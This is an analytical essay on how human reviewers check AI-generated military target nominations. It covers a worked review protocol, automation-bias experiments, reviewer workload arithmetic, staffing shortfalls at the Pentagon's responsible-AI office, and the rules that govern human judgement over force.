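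A language model told to argue against a nomination will nearly always find an objection. If it produces a plausible one for 95% of real launchers and 99% of other trucks, the staff learn almost nothing from the fact that it objected, so they need to check whether the objection is correct. They could require the model to cite a record or a detail in a picture, and the analyst could ignore any objection without such a citation.

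A human reviewer can share errors too, and a second sceptic with the same file on the Minab school might have found nothing to object to. Different evidence, such as a new image or a search of local business listings, is likely to help more than a different reviewer. The challenger should also form a view before hearing the first analyst's conclusion, and needs the authority to hold up a nomination. This is the most demanding measure here, because it takes a second skilled person away from other work.

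### One nomination under review

The truck under the trees can go through a review that combines the better-supported measures. The review leaves out the arguing model and explanations of the label. The times and figures are invented, and this combination of measures is untested.

| Step | What happens | Time added | Chance of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judgement without the label | The analyst sees the picture and the other intelligence, and writes "30% launcher, probably a tanker". | 60 seconds | 30% |
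| 2. Label with its local record | The screen shows "launcher" in a faint box, with the model's record in woodland. | 15 seconds | 46% |
| 3. Age and source | The satellite picture is two days old, and the radio signal could have come from the farmhouse. | 45 seconds | 46% |
| 4. Question | The analyst and the label disagree, so the software asks what would tell a launcher from a tanker. The analyst answers: a view from the side. | 60 seconds | 46% |
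| 5. Fresh look | A drone films the truck from the side. | 8 minutes | – |
| 6. Second reading | Another analyst studies the new film without seeing the label or the first analyst's view. | 2 minutes | see below |

Step 2 uses the model's record on trucks in woodland that analysts found doubtful. Among these, the model labelled 60% of the launchers and 30% of the other trucks "launcher", so the label has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 30/70 by 2 gives odds of 6/7, or a probability of 46%. Because the record covers only trucks that analysts found doubtful, it partly allows for the model and the analyst working from the same picture. The calculation doesn't use the score of 0.87.

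Step 3 does not change the estimate, but it stops the analyst from counting the fused radio signal and satellite picture as support. What happens after step 6 depends on the second analyst's report.

| Second analyst's report | Reported for launchers | Reported for other trucks | Chance of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launch rail | 70% | 3.5% | 94% |
| Neither | 28% | 36.5% | 40% |
| Hose fittings | 2% | 60% | 3% |

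With the 90% threshold from the earlier example, the nomination would go forward to the lawyers and the commander only if the second analyst identified a launch rail. If the analyst identified hose fittings, the nomination would end. If the analyst can make out neither, the staff should keep watching the truck or withdraw the nomination.

The review adds 13 minutes per nomination, ten of them for the new film and the second reading. Fully reviewing 1,000 nominations would take about 217 hours. If all of them went through steps 1 to 3 and only 150 needed the rest, the total would be about 61 hours, or three hours each for a cell of 20. Palantir claims that one person can plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, and 61 hours is about 15 times that.

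Some crews have much less than three hours. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. That is enough time to read a display of how often the system mistakes aircraft for missiles, but not to consult a second analyst. Someone has to make the other checks before the shift begins.

The review misses cases where the analyst and the model make the same mistake, because the software doesn't display its question when they agree. The staff could cover part of this gap by also sending a random one in 20 of the other 850 nominations through steps 4 to 6, which would take about eight more hours. Those cases would also show how often the model is right when analysts agree with it, a figure that is also needed for the record at step 2.

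## What can training, staffing and rules change?

The review of the truck under the trees takes 13 minutes and needs an analyst trained in what to look for. Analysts have that time only if there are enough of them to handle what the system sends. Rules can require a commander to provide both the training and the time.

### Lessons about automation errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. In one, half of the 80 students had an aid that told them when something needed a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to report six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions, although checking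 the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. The table shows how many of six false instructions the students followed after each kind of training.

| Training | False instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Students may check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| Students must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learn how people come to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

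The lesson about errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. Without the lesson, the order to check made no significant difference. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction also made no significant difference. The same was true of adding a second crew member, though that person also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. A second reviewer with other duties may help just as little.

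None of the remedies reduced omission errors. An instruction on the screen can prompt people to check, but they get no such prompt when the aid displays nothing. A unit that wants analysts to find the launchers its model misses therefore probably has to schedule searches of images the model hasn't marked, since training won't prompt those searches.

This lesson worked better than Vicente and Matute's general warning that AI makes mistakes, perhaps because it explained how each error happens and how to prevent it. But the students started the task straight after the lesson, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last a week.

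### Practice with an aid that fails

People can also learn about an aid's failures by experiencing them in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw wrong diagnoses during training, and they looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis. People who later followed a false diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least. With only 24 participants, the experiment is better evidence that practice with failures increases checking than that it prevents errors.

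An armed force could continue this practice on the job by planting labels it knows to be wrong. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each label, two planted errors a shift would add 20 minutes' work and give the analyst something to find even when real mistakes are rare. The force could also use the planted errors to estimate how often analysts catch wrong labels. Twenty analysts would see 200 planted errors in five days, and if they caught 150, their true catch rate would probably lie between 69% and 81%.

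The unit would have to make sure no planted label could reach a commander as a real target. It would also have to keep planted errors fairly rare, because analysts who see too many would learn to distrust a good system.

### Accountability

Making people answer for their decisions might also encourage them to check the system's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. A unit that holds its analysts accountable for how many nominations they clear shouldn't expect the same benefit.

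The effect was weaker among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios alone, and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so a researcher's questions may add little to their sense of accountability. The same could be true of officers who already answer for unlawful strikes. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins notes that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

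### Pay, feedback and a 30-second limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the effects of incentives and time limits using questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot on six of the seven questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others.

In an experiment with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with pay and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the rest. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

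Even with pay and feedback, people got only 46% of questions right when the available chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, which matters because a targeting cell could reward accuracy but seldom learns quickly whether a nomination was right. Planted errors are one of the few ways to give analysts immediate feedback.

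A registered trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, was due to run in early October 2026. Its design uses three levels of pay and an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, so it may show how pay alone affects reliance on the AI.

Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments gave 228 people 30 seconds per question and let 257 others take as long as they liked. The researchers then pooled all their experiments and found that time pressure multiplied the odds of following the AI's faulty answer, as opposed to rejecting it and getting the question right, by 3.19. This doesn't mean that people followed faulty answers three times as often. The table shows what happened when people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The figures for people without a time limit are approximate because they are calculated from the changes the researchers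 report.

| What people did | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The odds tripled mainly because there were fewer correct answers, while the share of people who followed the chatbot barely changed. In the time-limit experiment alone, people followed wrong advice slightly less often with the limit (72%) than without it (75%). The odds ratio of 3.19 is also very uncertain, with a range from 1.03 to 9.88.

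In targeting, an analyst who only has to accept or reject the label "launcher" can stop a mistake by rejecting it, without knowing what the truck really is. But a planner who rejects a course of action needs a better one, and the experiment suggests that 30 seconds is often too short to find it. People under the 30-second limit also followed right advice less often (67%) than wrong advice (72%). The difference from the untimed group could be due to chance, but these figures give no evidence that hurried people could tell good advice from bad.

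People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) concludes that the danger peaks when the keenest users of AI are the ones who challenge its answers least. A commander might therefore hesitate to staff a targeting cell with people who volunteered to use the new tool.

### Reviewer-hours

Reviewing 1,000 nominations at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. Twenty reviewers who did nothing else would each need eight hours and 20 minutes. If the system's output doubles but the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, they will have five minutes for each case.

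Errors can grow faster than output. In this illustration, 10% of nominations are wrong. Reviewers approve every correct nomination but catch fewer of the wrong ones as they get less time per case.

| Nominations | Minutes per case | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| 4,000 | 2.5 | 400 | 40% | 240 |

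Doubling the output from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the number of correct targets and quadruples the number of mistakes. We don't know how much time affects the number of errors image analysts catch. The effect may be weaker than assumed here, since extra time alone barely helped in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment.

To keep ten minutes per case at 2,000 nominations, the unit would need 40 reviewers, or 20 working shifts of nearly 17 hours. Filling one seat around the clock takes 3.5 people if each works 48 of the week's 168 hours, so 20 seats take 70 people, before allowing for leave or courses. A cell of 20 people, the size reported for the 18th Airborne Corps, could keep only five or six seats filled around the clock. Six people would need almost 28 hours to give 1,000 nominations ten minutes each.

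A unit that can't add reviewers can limit how many nominations it accepts. Twenty reviewers working an eight-hour shift can check 960 nominations at ten minutes per nomination. A commander who sets that as the maximum has to choose which nominations matter most. Without a maximum, each reviewer decides separately how much checking to skip, and nobody records those decisions.

An essay in War on the Rocks puts the pace of the war with Iran at about 86 seconds per decision, which is 24 hours divided by 1,000 strikes. That assumes a single officer approves every strike without sleeping. Twenty people on duty throughout, splitting the strikes between them, would have about 29 minutes for each. If they use that time well, a separate officer can reasonably approve each target in 86 seconds.

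### Unfilled posts

Someone also has to write the lessons, plant the errors and check whether they work. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office responsible for this kind of work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), in February the office had filled three of its ten responsible-AI posts. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter specifying how often it must meet.

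The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, so it can't show how common these gaps are.

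The empty posts affect work done before a nomination is checked, so filling them wouldn't give reviewers more time. The office has more than 100 projects for each of its three staff, compared with more than 30 each if it had ten. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the shortage could make it harder to teach the force about AI, including when to avoid handing a decision to a machine. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and define the council's duties, but officials had said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. The shortage comes on top of the cuts that had left Central Command with one civilian-harm specialist before the Minab strike.

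### What the rules require

None of the main rules sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of nominations per reviewer.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover software that only recommends? | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of precaution in attack | Law | Yes, like any other way of choosing targets | Do everything feasible to verify the target |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding inside the Pentagon | No | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force |
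| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary commitment | Yes | Training that reduces automation bias |
| UN expert group's drafts (2025) | Not in force | No | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |

The duty of precaution also requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Whether a precaution is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones, so staff shortages can matter. But a commander partly creates those circumstances. If 20 reviewers can verify 960 fixed sites in a shift and the commander orders strikes on 2,000, it is hard to argue that verifying the rest was impossible when those strikes could have waited a day. The argument is much stronger for a launcher that is about to fire, or for an opening attack that depends on surprise.

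Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that commanders are legally responsible for targeting decisions but that the law sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in making them. The Pentagon's repeated assurance that it follows the law is therefore weak evidence of how much checking takes place.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for adequate training and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements would be useful for Maven, but the directive doesn't cover software that only makes recommendations.

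In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to addressing the problem. States that endorse it say they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It doesn't specify the training, so a single slide warning that AI can be wrong would arguably be enough, as would a year of practice with planted errors. Nobody inspects the training that states provide.

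The UN expert group works under a treaty on conventional weapons, and its 2025 drafts concern only autonomous weapons. Maven falls outside that category if an officer approves each of its nominations, however brief the approval. The group was due to report to the treaty's members at a conference in November 2026.

American doctrine may be moving towards less human involvement. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, a chapter on the future describes possible systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The document states that this needs clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts may be right, since the official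 was describing current practice. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, report that senators are trying to restrict the department's use of AI, but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

### Can people judge at this speed?

Supporters of these systems argue that trained crews can use them well and thereby spare civilians. The War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI inside the review to find precedents, clarify the likely harm to civilians and produce arguments against each nomination. The essay gives no data. Other evidence supports this view, although none of it measures lives saved in a war. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, a short lesson reduced commission errors among Skitka's students, and people with AI usually outperform people alone. Software could also have compared old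 and new pictures of the school in Minab faster than any analyst.

Critics hold that an approval at machine speed isn't a real judgement. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) warns that an officer could take only seconds to approve a recommendation based on partly invented intelligence. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval may not amount to control. Critics can point to the officers who described spending 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, an account the Israeli military disputes, and to the reviewers who passed the school in Minab as a target. They can also cite experiments in which people followed most of an AI's wrong answers. But no published study has measured how many wrong nominations a trained crew approves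 with 20 seconds for each, compared with ten minutes.

A commander may also need only a minute to approve a target that others have already reviewed, such as a bridge that analysts spent an hour on last month and that someone confirmed this morning had not changed. A minute is far too short for a building that software proposed an hour ago and nobody has examined. The log of earlier checks matters more than the time spent on the final approval, because that time could be the same in both cases.

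Some judgements take time even when the target has been identified perfectly. The essay describes a hypothetical commander in a compound near a treasured cultural site, who is also in secret contact with people exploring a ceasefire. A lawful strike might wreck the talks. An officer can't weigh that in 86 seconds, and training in automation bias wouldn't help, because the machine has made no error. Planners could solve part of the problem by listing in advance the people and places that need a senior decision, but the list would cover only the complications they had foreseen.

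The two camps agree more than they seem to. The essay's author accepts that no military can keep its present form of oversight at this pace, and wants governments to agree which judgements will stay with humans before they fully integrate the systems. At the September hearing, a former officer called for specialised training. The camps disagree mostly about whether a redesigned review would work and whether armed forces should slow down until someone has shown that it does.

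An armed force could test part of this by giving trained and untrained crews the same list with planted errors, at several speeds, and counting the mistakes each group approved. It is harder to determine whether AI has reduced or increased civilian deaths, because that requires a record of which strikes used it. Hehir writes that when the department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.
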